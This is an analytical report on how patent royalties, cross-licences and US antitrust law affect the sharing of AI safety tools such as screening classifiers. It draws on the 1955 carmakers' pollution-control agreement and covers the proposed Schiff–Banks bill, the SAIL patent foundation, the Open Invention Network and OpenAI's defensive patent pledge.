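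A hypothetical example shows how each type of fee affects the use of a screening classifier. Suppose that screening a query is worth between 0 and 1 cent to a developer, with all values equally common, and that each screening costs 0.2 cents to run. The developer screens a query whenever the value exceeds the cost.

With no royalty, the developer screens 80% of queries and gains an average of 0.4 cents on each, or 0.32 cents averaged over all queries. A royalty of 0.1 cents per screened query raises the cost of screening to 0.3 cents, so the developer screens only 70%. Its gain per query falls by 0.075 cents, to 0.245 cents. The patent owner receives 0.07 cents of that loss, and nobody receives the remaining 0.005 cents.

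A fixed fee doesn't affect the decision about any single query, but it can stop a small developer from using the classifier at all. An annual fee of $25,000 is worth paying only if the developer has more than about 7.8 million queries a year ($25,000 divided by 0.32 cents). A membership fee like the one the Shared AI License Foundation charges works the same way.

| Queries a year | No fee | Royalty of 0.1 cents | Fixed fee of $25,000 |
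| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million | Screens 4 million, gains $16,000 | Screens 3.5 million, gains $12,250 | Screens none |
| 1 billion | Screens 800 million, gains $3.2 million | Screens 700 million, gains $2.45 million | Screens 800 million, gains $3.175 million |

The small developer would prefer the royalty and the large one would prefer the fixed fee, which becomes cheaper than the royalty above about 33 million queries a year.

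The H.264 schedule combined the two approaches. Its free allowance protected small manufacturers, and its cap turned the royalty into a fixed fee for the biggest ones. A manufacturer that knows it will reach the cap in a given year can ignore the per-unit price for that whole year. Under VCL Advance's current prices, reaching the cap takes sales of about 100 million devices in the richer countries. Companies between the allowance and the cap still save money by leaving the feature out.

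A similar schedule for the classifier might exempt the first 10 million queries and cap the annual bill at $25,000. The small and large developers would then both screen as much as if the patent were free. A developer with 30 million queries would still have a reason to screen less.

Even with no royalty, the developer screens less than would be best for the public, because it counts only its own gain. Suppose that screening a query is worth an extra 0.15 cents, on average, to people who have no dealings with the developer. Screening would then be best for the public whenever it was worth more than 0.05 cents to the developer, which is 95% of the time. Removing the royalty raises screening from 70% to 80%, and getting to 95% would take a subsidy or a legal requirement.

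The royalty also looks more harmful when the benefit to outsiders is counted. It leads the developer to stop screening some queries, and screening each of these was worth, on average, only 0.05 cents more to the developer than it cost. Adding the 0.15 cents of benefit to outsiders raises the average loss per query fourfold, to 0.2 cents.

The example is simpler than real life. A developer can't know what screening a query is worth before looking at the query, so it would more likely choose which products to protect, or screen answers but not prompts. The queries with the least value to the developer could also be the most dangerous to everyone else.

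### Paying for the invention

Eltzroth and Dini argue that royalty-free licensing deprives inventors of the income that pays for the next round of research, including the many projects that fail. They also consider compulsory reciprocity unfair, because a company with a large patent portfolio gives up its income from every user of the format, while a company with no patents gives up nothing.

Some US officials share their concern. Dina Kallay, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in September 2025 that when powerful companies require free licences from one another, they may in effect be fixing royalties at zero.

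AV1 and AV2 show that expensive research can continue without royalties, but the companies funding it benefit in other ways. A streaming service that sends 30% less data for the same picture pays less for delivery, and it saves more if other companies build the format into their phones and televisions. Microsoft had similar reasons for wanting low H.264 fees.

A company has less financial reason to sponsor a safety classifier than a video codec. In the example, the developer pays 0.2 cents each time the classifier runs, and part of the benefit goes to outsiders. A large developer might still fund classifier research to protect itself, but it would have less reason to help rivals use the result than Netflix has to get AV1 onto more televisions. It would have some reason to help them, because a disaster at one AI company could bring stricter rules for all of them.

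Developers could instead pay the patent owner a lump sum. If they handle a billion queries a year between them, the 0.1-cent royalty earns the owner $700,000 a year and leaves the developers $750,000 worse off. Any yearly payment between those two amounts would benefit both sides if the owner made the patent free in return. The developers would also screen another 100 million queries. But each developer would benefit from the deal even if it contributed nothing, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

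## Carmakers' royalty-free pollution patents and the antitrust limits on sharing

When each company hopes that a rival will pay for a safety invention, the companies can agree to develop it together and share the results for free. US carmakers did this with pollution controls in 1955. In 1969 the Justice Department sued them, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay the controls. The agreement is probably the closest precedent for AI developers sharing safety patents, because the carmakers were direct competitors and the inventions protected the public, including people who hadn't bought a car.

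### The 1955 agreement

By the early 1950s researchers had identified cars as a major source of smog. On 1 July 1955 General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors signed a cross-licence on pollution controls through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association (AMA). It covered existing and later patents, and the companies renewed it periodically until the government sued. They also promised to exchange technical data under the direction of an AMA engineering committee.

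The arrangement also barred each company from publishing its development data or offering a finished device to the public unless the others agreed, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a ruling in later private lawsuits.

The best evidence that free sharing can work is a device General Motors developed to control fumes from the crankcase, the casing around the lower part of the engine. Unburned fuel leaks into the crankcase past the pistons, and older cars vented the fumes into the air. The device feeds them back into the engine. TIME reported in 1969 that it cost the buyer $5 to $10 and that all cars had carried it, royalty-free, since the 1963 models. A $1 royalty would have added 10% to 20% to the price.

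But the Justice Department alleged that the carmakers could have installed the device nationwide a year earlier and had agreed not to. The free licence removed the legal obstacle to using it but gave no one a reason to install it sooner.

### Why free sharing can weaken the motive to be first

Pollution controls made cars more expensive without making them better to drive, so carmakers had little to gain from fitting them before the law required it. But if one company patented a device and regulators then made it compulsory, the others would have to pay that company. The cross-licence removed this risk, and Justice Department lawyers thought this probably explained why the carmakers had shown so little interest in several promising inventions.

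In a made-up example, four carmakers each sell a million cars a year. A pollution control costs $10 per car to build, regulators will require it as soon as somebody shows that it works, and the carmakers can't raise their prices to cover it. In the second row, the inventor charges its rivals $3 per car.

| What happens | Inventor's yearly cost | Each rival's yearly cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody invents the device | None | None |
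| One company invents it and charges a royalty | $1 million | $13 million |
| One company invents it and shares it for free | $10 million | $10 million |

With royalties, a company that expects somebody to succeed can save $12 million a year by inventing first. Under free sharing, inventing first saves it nothing and leaves it with the research costs. Every company is best off if nobody invents anything, but only royalties make it risky to do no research.

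Competition alone might not have cleaned the air. Donald Diggs, a technical manager at the chemical company Du Pont, wrote in 1962 that no carmaker could justify an extensive research programme, because a competitor might come up with something less effective but cheaper. He thought the only incentive was to barely solve the problem at the lowest cost. A Ford engineer told an outside inventor's employee in 1963 that Ford could do nothing and stay competitive as long as General Motors and Chrysler did nothing either. Both remarks describe a motive to cut pollution that would have been weak even without a cross-licence. The pressure in the example comes from the prospect of regulation, and free sharing removes that pressure.

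AI developers have somewhat better reasons to invest in safeguards than the carmakers did, because a screening classifier also protects the developer that owns it, and business customers may ask for one. A developer that licenses its patent for free keeps those benefits and loses only its lead over rivals. The carmakers' experience applies more closely to safeguards that mainly protect outsiders, such as one that stops a model from helping a customer attack someone else.

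### The terms that went beyond the licence

The Justice Department's complaint wasn't mainly about sharing patents. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which fourteen other states joined, lists the additional terms that the carmakers had allegedly agreed:

- to install pollution controls only on a common date;
- to restrict publicity about their research;
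- to appraise outsiders' patents jointly;
- to insist that an outsider who licensed one of them give all of them equally good terms (the "most-favoured-purchaser" rule).

The carmakers' common date for installing devices mattered most. In January 1961 a Ford manager saw no reason why the crankcase device, already an option on 1961 cars, could not go on every 1962 model. American Motors and Studebaker-Packard were willing to fit it to all their 1962 cars, but none of the carmakers did so. According to evidence the government gathered, they then tried to delay national installation until at least 1964, but gave way after Senator Maurine Neuberger asked them to act and raised the possibility of legislation.

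One industry witness pointed out that a common date could speed up some companies as well as delay others, because some had felt pushed into adopting devices before they were ready. A common date also protects a company from being the only one whose cars cost more. But a legal deadline does the same without letting the slowest company influence the date, and California was already setting such deadlines.

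The limits on publicity removed another reward for being first. Chrysler had developed the Cleaner Air Package, a set of engine adjustments that reduced exhaust pollution, and in early 1964 it began supplying Los Angeles County with cars that had the package. It delivered about 1,000, and the county decided to buy Chryslers wherever it could. Ford's president, Arjay Miller, complained in a handwritten note that Chrysler was getting the good publicity and the sales while giving up nothing. Competition over safety should work this way, but the other carmakers treated it as a breach of their understanding. Chrysler then joined them in a plan to wait until the 1967 models.

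The deadlock broke in June 1964, when California approved four exhaust-control devices, all from companies outside the car industry. State law made exhaust controls compulsory about a year after at least two devices had been certified, so 1966 models would need them. By August the carmakers had announced that they could meet the 1966 date with their own systems. Ford had been preparing for 1966 all along, while one of its internal documents recommended keeping 1967 as the company's public position.

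Joint appraisal and the most-favoured-purchaser rule threatened to weaken this kind of outside pressure. An inventor who approaches four carmakers separately can make them compete for the patent. If they appraise it together, the inventor faces a single buyer. If the inventor must offer them all the same terms, no carmaker gains by signing first. A university or small safety company selling a screening method to AI developers would be in the same position, and a pool of non-essential AI patents like the one Kasap proposes would need safeguards against these practices.

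Justice Department lawyers did not think they could prove one of the allegations, a boycott of the four outside devices, because the carmakers' own systems compared well with those devices on simplicity, performance and cost.

### The carmakers' defence

The companies denied wrongdoing. According to TIME, Chrysler argued that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to cooperate on the problem.

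They also argued that they would have achieved less alone. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how four separate programmes would have turned out. Real noted that each company still claimed major contributions of its own to the controls then in use, and judged the results of their cooperation "less than spectacular".

A Ford official wrote that the industry had not offered the crankcase device nationally with the 1961 models because California had established a need for it and other states had not. The argument was reasonable, since Los Angeles has unusual geography, with mountains and layers of warm air that trap pollution, but it doesn't explain why companies that were willing to go ahead nationally in 1962 waited for the other companies.

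### A settlement without findings

A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and indicted no one. The Justice Department filed a civil suit in January 1969 and settled it that autumn, so no court decided whether the carmakers had conspired to delay pollution controls. The settlement was a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial or an admission of guilt.

Many states and cities objected to the decree. They wanted an admission or a trial because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them claim *treble damages*, the triple compensation that US antitrust law gives successful private plaintiffs. Judge Jesse Curtis approved the decree anyway in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (Curtis, 1970). He reasoned that the government had obtained nearly everything it could have won at trial, and that it might have lost there because its case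 rested on a "novel and unadjudicated theory".

The private suits failed for a different reason. States and cities asked the court to make the carmakers fit pollution controls to old cars at their own expense. Real assumed for the ruling that the companies had agreed to delay the devices, but still dismissed 34 cases. He held that antitrust law protects competition, and that the plaintiffs were asking him to clean up a nuisance. An appeals court agreed. The digest in Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) quotes the court's conclusion that the harm was "environmental, not economic in the antitrust sense".

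Antitrust law was therefore a poor remedy for people who had breathed the smog. If AI developers agreed to hold back a safeguard, the government might stop them, but a court might have no power under antitrust law to repair the damage to people harmed in the meantime.

For a company thinking of sharing its patents, the most useful part of the 1973 ruling is a footnote in which Real wrote that the cross-licensing agreement itself "creates no illegality under the antitrust laws", citing a 1931 Supreme Court decision. The case against the carmakers rested on what they had allegedly done with the agreement.

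### What the decrees allowed

The 1969 decree barred the carmakers from cross-licensing future patents on pollution controls to one another and from exchanging unpublished, confidential information about applied research. It made exceptions for basic research, for equipment and methods for testing the controls, and for tests of advanced prototypes. If a court drew the same line for AI, an AI developer could share its test software with rivals, but not the unpublished know-how behind its classifier.

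Sharing a pollution-control device can leave carmakers with less to compete over. There is good reason to treat testing differently, because a shared way of measuring exhaust fumes makes it easier to see whose car is cleanest, which gives them more to compete over.

By 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers wanted the restrictions to lapse. The court first agreed, then reversed itself because the parties had not followed the procedure Congress requires for changing such decrees, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

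The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the old decree in November 1982 and was due to expire after five years. It no longer banned exchanges of confidential information, and it expressly allowed lawful joint research. A carmaker had to send the Justice Department a copy of the more worrying kinds of agreement when it signed them. The department's silence did not count as approval, and the department could still sue later.

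| Term | How it could slow down pollution controls | Treatment in the 1982 judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence on specific existing patents | Hardly at all, since the inventor has already done the work | Allowed without notice |
| Cross-licence that includes future patents | Removes part of the reward for the next invention | Company must file a copy |
| Limits on publicity | Deny the first company credit with customers and regulators | Company must file a copy |
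| Joint valuation of outsiders' patents | Leaves an inventor with only one buyer | Company must file a copy |
| Most-favoured-purchaser rule | Removes the advantage of signing first | Company must file a copy |
| Agreement to delay installation | Makes the fastest company wait for the slowest | Banned |

The judgment also ordered the carmakers to license their pollution patents royalty-free to anyone who asked in writing. The order covered US patents and applications dating from before 29 October 1969 that had been part of the cross-licence. If a carmaker owed someone else royalties on a licensee's sales, it could pass them on to the licensee. Licensees could challenge a patent's validity and keep their licence, which is more generous than the defensive-termination clauses in many AI licences.

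Many of these patents were close to expiring. US patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so any granted before November 1965 had already expired. But opening the patents to everyone addressed a weakness of the 1955 arrangement, which gave free access to existing carmakers but not to a company that wanted to make and sell pollution controls.

The court dealt with unpublished know-how separately, ordering the trade association to give the Environmental Protection Agency copies of technical reports that the companies had exchanged in the two years before the 1969 decree. The reports, by then at least thirteen years old, included General Motors' work on a charcoal canister that captures fuel vapour and a Toyota report on catalytic converters.

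### What the law allows AI developers now

The Sherman Act, the 1890 law behind the carmakers' case, still governs agreements between competitors in the United States. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A licence on a single safety patent would normally fall under this more lenient test.

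From 2000 until December 2024, companies could also consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The guidelines gave joint research some protection from antitrust challenges if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. When the agencies withdrew the guidelines, they referred companies to the statutes and court decisions and offered no replacement. The withdrawal may matter less to AI safety than it appears, because a group that included every leading developer would have struggled to identify three independent rivals.

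A company can still describe a planned arrangement to the Justice Department and ask for a *business review letter*, which states the department's current enforcement intentions. The pool for the MPEG-2 video format received a favourable letter in 1997, as did Avanci in 2020. A letter covers only the plan the company described, and it doesn't stop anyone else from suing. It would not have bound the states and cities that pursued the carmakers.

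Congress gave some joint research firmer protection in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Companies that notify the government of a research venture face actual rather than treble damages if they lose an antitrust case, and courts must apply the rule of reason. Standards bodies can get similar protection. Neither protection covers competitors who exchange price or cost information that the project doesn't reasonably need.

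AI developers already share some safety information under existing law. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. Warning a rival about a new jailbreak is easier to defend under antitrust law than the carmakers' exchanges, as long as each company remains free to fix the problem, publish the fix and advertise it.

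### The Schiff–Banks bill

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, to give AI developers more certainty. The bill would exempt from antitrust law sharing information or assistance to deal with serious AI risks, and agreeing to delay or limit AI development because of them (Schiff and Banks, 2026).

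The first exemption could cover all three kinds of safety tool. The bill defines "assistance" to include software, hardware, data, personnel and other resources. A developer could therefore give a rival its classifier, its prompt collection and an engineer to install them. The definition doesn't mention patent licences, but it isn't exhaustive, and a court might count them as "other resources".

The bill limits the exemption to certain risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human oversight. It also covers AI that improves itself in ways that create those dangers, and the theft or copying of models, especially by hostile states. It doesn't mention fraud, bias or harm to a user's mental health. The exemption would probably cover sharing the Petri tests for deceptive attempts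 to evade oversight, for example, but not those for flattery.

Companies must also act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, though the definition of that phrase allows an "insubstantial" part of the action to be for something else. A company that receives help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses.

If somebody sues, the company claiming the exemption has to show that it more likely than not met the conditions. A developer therefore couldn't get a case thrown out merely by calling the exchange safety work. It might have to produce emails and witnesses, as the carmakers did.

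The sharing exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The limit on exchanging price and cost information could cause practical trouble, because a developer would want to know how much computing a rival's safeguard needs before adopting it, which is close to asking what it costs. OpenAI has published a figure for the computing used by its own safety reasoning, and publishing such figures avoids the problem better than exchanging them privately would.

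| Activity | Would the sharing exemption probably cover it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving a rival software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons | Yes | Software counts as assistance, and the bill lists the risk |
| Lending confidential test questions about nerve agents | Yes, if the recipient controls their use | Data counts as assistance |
| Sharing a tool that detects flattery | Probably not | The bill doesn't list the risk |
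| Agreeing what all members will pay an outside inventor | No | This would be price-fixing by buyers |
| Agreeing not to advertise a better safeguard | No | This withholds information instead of providing it |
| Agreeing on a common date for introducing a safeguard | Not as sharing | This restricts each company's decisions instead of helping it |

### Free and priced licences under the bill

The bill doesn't mention royalties, and no court has interpreted it, so its effect on patent licences has to be inferred. A free licence would fit its wording more easily than a priced one.

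A developer that charges for a safety patent is trying to earn money as well as reduce risk, and its rivals could argue that earning money is more than an insubstantial part of its purpose. The developer might answer that the fee only recovers the cost of the research, but it would have to open its accounts to prove that.

Royalties are a further difficulty because two companies can't agree on one without discussing a price, although the exclusion may be aimed at the prices of competing products rather than the price of the licence. A royalty per prompt is a bigger problem than a flat fee because the owner needs regular reports on how many prompts its rival screens. An independent administrator could collect those reports and keep them confidential, as patent pools often do.

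A royalty-free licence can still raise antitrust concerns. If it requires the recipient to open all its AI patents in return, the owner gains access to technology unrelated to safety, and the licence no longer serves only safety. A reciprocity condition limited to patents on the same kind of safeguard would be easier to defend. Competitors that jointly decide to charge nothing could also face Dina Kallay's objection that they are fixing royalties at zero.

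The bill would leave priced licences under the ordinary rule of reason rather than make them illegal. Companies have licensed patents to their competitors under that rule for more than a century.

### Agreements to slow down

The second exemption would let developers agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, if their sole purpose was to reduce one of the listed risks. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't need its permission, and the notice would stay confidential.

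The notice matters because a slowdown restricts what each company can do, whereas sharing a tool increases it. Yet the bill's express ban on price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets applies only to the sharing exemption, so the exclusive-purpose test would have to stop companies from using a slowdown as cover for those practices.

For both activities, the government could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the government showed that the arrangement was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. The second ground would suit a case like the carmakers'. If AI developers sincerely believed that a new safeguard needed another year of testing and agreed to hold it back, the government could stop them by showing that the delay was more dangerous than the safeguard.

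### Whether sharing needs an exemption

The argument for the bill is strongest where companies mainly fear private lawsuits. A business review letter can't prevent those, and the risk of treble damages is frightening for a company that earns nothing from sharing a safeguard. An exemption would also cover arrangements that don't resemble a formal research venture, such as lending a rival some engineers for a week during an attack.

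The 1973 ruling weakens the case for the bill, since the judge saw nothing illegal in the carmakers' cross-licence. A developer that shares a classifier and doesn't limit what rivals do with their own classifiers is already in a fairly strong legal position. Cautious lawyers might also not be reassured by a defence that their client has to prove at trial, so the bill could mostly protect the companies that least need it.

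The carmakers' history also suggests a gap in Schiff and Banks's bill, which requires notice of slowdowns but not of cross-licences, publicity limits or joint valuations of outsiders' patents. The carmakers' engineers exchanged useful technical data under the same committee through which the companies agreed to withhold devices from the public, so outsiders could not easily tell the helpful parts of the arrangement from the harmful ones. The 1982 judgment dealt with this by making companies file the riskier agreements with the government. A similar filing rule for the terms the bill leaves out would cost companies very little and let officials see those terms before they delayed anything.

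A developer that wants to give away one patent can avoid most of these problems by announcing a free licence on its own, because the Sherman Act's ban on restraints of trade applies to agreements, not to one company's independent decisions. A group that wants access to all its members' patents, including those they haven't yet applied for, needs an agreement. Its members can preserve their incentive to compete by leaving each company free to introduce a safeguard whenever it likes, advertise it, and buy a better one from outside the group.

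## The Shared AI License Foundation: royalty-free patents among AI developers

Through the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), nine companies have agreed to share their patents on *foundation models*, large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. Anthropic, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and the biotechnology company Genentech launched SAIL on 8 April 2026. Members pay $25,000 a year and owe one another no royalties.

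The founders wanted fewer patent disputes, and their announcement doesn't mention AI safety. But some safety techniques are ways of training or running a foundation model, so the licence may cover them.

### How SAIL works

The founders had started work about a year earlier, according to *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026), an article for the regulatory news service MLex. They make up SAIL's board, to which eBay and TD Bank Group send observers. The payments company Block and the design-software company Figma joined as ordinary members. Jamster Capital, founded by John Amster, runs the organisation from day to day. Amster also co-founded RPX, which acquires patents to protect its clients from lawsuits.

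In its launch announcement, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026) warned that some AI patents would "inevitably" end up with firms that make their money by enforcing them. SAIL can partly protect its members from such firms. Under US law, the buyer of a patent generally has to respect the licences its previous owner granted, so if IBM sold a covered patent to one of these firms, the firm would have trouble using it against Anthropic. SAIL can't protect members from a patent that comes from a university or a bankrupt start-up that never joined, which is the problem Microsoft had with Eolas.

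The fee is low by the standards of patent law. If a typical dispute costs $2 million, membership pays for itself by reducing the annual chance of a dispute over licensed patents by 1.25 percentage points.

The law firm CMS describes the licence as worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive, non-transferable and non-sublicensable in *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026). "Non-sublicensable" means that a member can't pass its permission on to anyone else. If Meta used another member's patented method to train the next version of Llama Guard, its free safety classifier, a hospital that downloaded the classifier and retrained it by the same method would need its own permission. Even a hospital that only ran the classifier might want a lawyer's opinion first.

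Commentators disagree about whether SAIL is a patent pool. CMS calls it one, as does the patent firm Marks & Clerk in *SAIL Foundation*. Scherer says it isn't, because nobody pays royalties, but a pool can license its patents for free. As in a pool, a company that joins SAIL signs once and gets licences from several owners. But the H.264 and HEVC pools sell licences to companies that own no patents and divide the income among those that do. At SAIL every licensee is also a licensor, and there is no income to divide, since the nine fees of $25,000 total $225,000 a year, which would pay for a small staff. SAIL is a cross-licence with many parties, and a pool only in the loosest sense.

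### Which safeguards the licence would cover

Section 6.5 of the membership agreement deals with "covered technologies". According to Scherer, the licence lets members use one another's patents in foundation models and in the software that enables them, including training software. It does not let members use the patents in hardware, user applications, user interfaces or versions of a foundation model built for a particular field.

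Whether a safeguard qualifies therefore depends on which of these descriptions it fits best. The answers below are based on one reading of the terms, which SAIL or a court could interpret differently.

The licence is most likely to cover a method of training the model itself. Suppose the imaginary developer finds a way to make a chatbot refuse requests for help with weapons without also refusing harmless chemistry questions. The licence should cover this method because the product is a foundation model and the method is used to train it. It might not cover a method that only worked on a model built for a particular field, such as one that advises doctors about doses.

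The screening classifier is harder to categorize. A patent owner could argue that it doesn't enable anything, because it is a separate model and the chatbot can run without it. But a developer may be unwilling to release a powerful model without a classifier, and the classifier often runs on the same system that delivers the model to every customer, which makes it look like enabling software. A newspaper that puts the same classifier in front of its own chatbot looks more like the maker of a user application. On this reading, Microsoft could use a rival's patented screening method in the cloud service where it sells access to models, but perhaps not in an office assistant that it builds on one of them.

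Test software has the same problem. Developers test a model repeatedly during training and use the grades to decide what to change, so a patented grading method could count as part of training. But a bank that runs the same tests on its finished customer-service chatbot is testing an application. A patent on a way of displaying the results would probably fall under user interfaces, which the licence excludes.

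The exclusions make commercial sense because they let members share the underlying technology and still compete on products. They suit safety tools less well, since a classifier that blocks requests for nerve-agent instructions is equally useful in the underlying technology or in a product. SAIL could remove most of the doubt about whether safety tools are covered by naming screening and evaluation software among the covered technologies.

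For the inventions it does cover, SAIL's approach avoids a weakness of the W3C's. Its licence depends on what the member uses the patent for, so it applies even if a worse alternative exists.

Marks & Clerk suggests that patents on widely used model technology may come to resemble standard-essential patents even without a standards body. But a company that needs a member's patent and hasn't joined SAIL would still have no FRAND promise to enforce, because without a standard, no one has made one. That could change in Europe, where, as CMS points out, the standards bodies working on rules for the EU's AI Act have patent policies that could produce real standard-essential patents.

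SAIL also covers only patents, so it would not affect the developer's prompt collection. CMS warns members that they have to deal with copyright and outsiders' patents separately.

### Who contributes the patents

The patent-data company LexisNexis, which has the same parent as MLex, estimated how many of the members' patents would qualify under section 6.5. Scherer gives the results:

| Member | Share of all qualifying patents | Share of its own portfolio that qualifies |
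| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 60.2% | 4.3% |
| Microsoft | 31.7% | 3% |
| Meta | At most 7.8% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic | 0.3% | 41.2% |

(Scherer doesn't give Meta's share of the total. The 7.8% is what remains for Meta and the smaller members together.)

IBM and Microsoft supply about 92% of the patents, so access to others' inventions can't be their main reason for joining. IBM contributes more patents than it receives licences to, but it gives up little because more than 95% of its portfolio stays outside the arrangement, where it can still earn royalties or deter lawsuits. AI and machine learning account for up to 15.4% of IBM's portfolio, so the exclusions seem to keep out more than two thirds of those patents.

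Microsoft has been open about wanting flexibility in how it uses its intellectual property. In *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* (Scherer, 2026), Dan Choi, one of the company's senior lawyers, says that AI requires a combination of intellectual-property tools. A company can license some patents for free through SAIL and charge for others.

Anthropic, by contrast, has very few patents to countersue with, so it can't deter lawsuits the way large technology companies do. For $25,000 a year and sharing its few patents, it gets protection from the covered patents of IBM, Microsoft and Meta. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, guessed that Anthropic sees patent licensing as one of the things that could slow it down. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit a company that cared little about owning patents.

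Genentech, Block and Figma haven't been active in patenting the technology that SAIL covers. Their motive is presumably protection too.

A count of patents doesn't measure their quality, and one patent on a technique that every developer uses could be worth more than a thousand minor ones. But LexisNexis also has an index that accounts for technological impact, and IBM and Microsoft lead on that too.

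The best-known figure about the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) is hard to interpret because sources describe it differently. SAIL announced that its members had "acquired and filed over 33,000 patent families since 2019". A *patent family* is the set of patents and applications that cover one invention in different countries. Scherer's article describes the 33,000 as patents on foundational AI, while ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* calls them patents and doesn't limit them to AI. Marks & Clerk gives a different figure, more than 20,000 patents, without explaining what it includes.

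The original announcement is the best guide, and its figure of 33,000 patent families covers inventions of every kind. Scherer's own percentages support this. If 4.3% of IBM's portfolio makes up 60.2% of the qualifying patents, IBM's whole portfolio must be about 14 times as large as the qualifying total. The multiple is 10.6 for Microsoft and at most 4.6 for Meta. Together the three own roughly 29 patents for every one that qualifies, so about 1,100 of the 33,000 families would qualify if the same ratio held. The true number could be much higher, because AI is more common among recent inventions than in the old portfolios, but it would still be a small fraction of 33,000.

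Anthropic's 0.3% of such a total is only a few patents, and almost none of its extensive safety research can be in them. This limits what SAIL can do for safety, whatever section 6.5 covers. Other members will learn more from Anthropic's papers, published code and engineers.

### The Open Invention Network

SAIL is modeled on the Open Invention Network (OIN), according to Linda Biel, who manages SAIL for Jamster Capital. IBM helped to found both. OIN began in 2005, when companies that relied on Linux, the free operating system, feared that patent owners would sue them. Its members license their patents to one another for use in Linux and related open-source programs. OIN now has more than 4,000 members from 157 countries.

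Agreements of this kind have to deal with companies that would like to take the licences and keep their own best patents back. The Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* has a rule for each of the obvious ways to try it:

| What a member does | What happens under OIN's agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Gets a new patent | The other members' licence covers it automatically |
| Stops sharing new patents | It must give 30 days' notice, and its own new patents remain covered for another year |
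| Sues another member over Linux | It loses its licence |
| Sues another member over a product that competes with Linux | The member it sued can suspend its licence until the case is dismissed |
| Sells a patent | The buyer is bound by the licence |

The extra year makes it harder for a member to leave in order to keep an invention for itself. Suppose the imaginary developer belonged to a network like OIN for AI safety and discovered a much better way to train classifiers. It couldn't give notice, wait a month and then patent the method for itself, because the other members would get a licence to anything it filed in the following year. It would stop receiving licences to their new patents as soon as the notice took effect, and its licence to the network's own patents would cover only the products it was already selling.

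Including future patents removes part of the reward for the next invention, as it did in the carmakers' agreement. OIN's members mostly don't mind, because they share the work on Linux itself and compete on what they build with it. AI developers, however, compete on the foundation models that SAIL covers.

SAIL is a separate contract and may handle all of this differently. CMS notes that SAIL publishes its licence terms and price, so a company can check them before joining. Cross-licences between large companies are usually confidential. The terms to check are those in the table. If SAIL covered only the patents that members owned on the day they joined, it would lose value every year, because AI techniques change quickly. If members could leave with little notice and take their patents with them, nobody could safely build a product that relied on the licence.

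OIN also differs from SAIL in publishing a list of the software packages its licence covers. A company can look up whether a program is covered, which it can't do with a phrase like "enabling software". A body that shared AI safety patents could draw up a similar list, starting with tools such as Inspect, Petri and Garak. The drawback, as with Apache 2.0, is that the licence might cover only the listed program, whereas SAIL's broader categories can cover the method itself.

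OIN can also add programs to its list. It must give members 60 days' notice of any change to the agreement, and a member can limit its commitment on 30 days' notice, so no member has to license patents on programs it didn't expect to be listed. In January 2026 OIN extended its coverage through a new agreement. Companies that had joined earlier keep the old coverage but must sign again to get the additions.

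### The developers that stayed out

In April 2026, OpenAI, Alphabet (Google's parent), Nvidia and xAI were not members of SAIL, and none of them answered MLex's request for comment. Amazon, which also has many AI patents, was not a member either. SAIL had contacted a wide range of companies by then, according to Biel, and it was still seeking members at the end of May. The law firm Morrison Foerster sponsored a recruiting reception, which it describes in *Come SAIL With Us* (2026).

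Castro expects membership to "snowball" if SAIL gathers momentum. This is plausible because each new member brings more patents and is one less company that might sue. The incentive to join is strongest for companies with few patents of their own. Google, by contrast, has enough AI patents to deter most rivals from suing without joining.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution offered a different explanation. He argued that several leading developers have less interest in open source or industry-wide standards because their tools are doing well and they want to keep them proprietary. That would be a better reason to withhold a model's weights than to avoid SAIL, which lets members keep their weights, code and data secret. Anthropic, for example, sells access to closed models and was a founder of SAIL.

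The gaps in membership matter more for safety than they would for a typical patent licence, because people need protection whichever company's chatbot they use. If either Google or Anthropic patented the best screening method, SAIL would give the other no right to use it.

### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI has separately pledged to use its patents only defensively, which is a conditional non-assertion pledge. Unlike SAIL's licence, it requires no fee and no patents in return, and a start-up or university can benefit from it without signing up.

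Dennis Crouch, a law professor who runs the patent blog Patently-O, criticised the pledge's terms as vague. The word "defensively" could mean that OpenAI will use a patent only against a company that has sued it for patent infringement, or it could also cover a company that has sued it over copyright or merely threatened to. A newspaper with a copyright claim against OpenAI would want to know which meaning applies before building its chatbot's safeguards on a method OpenAI had patented.

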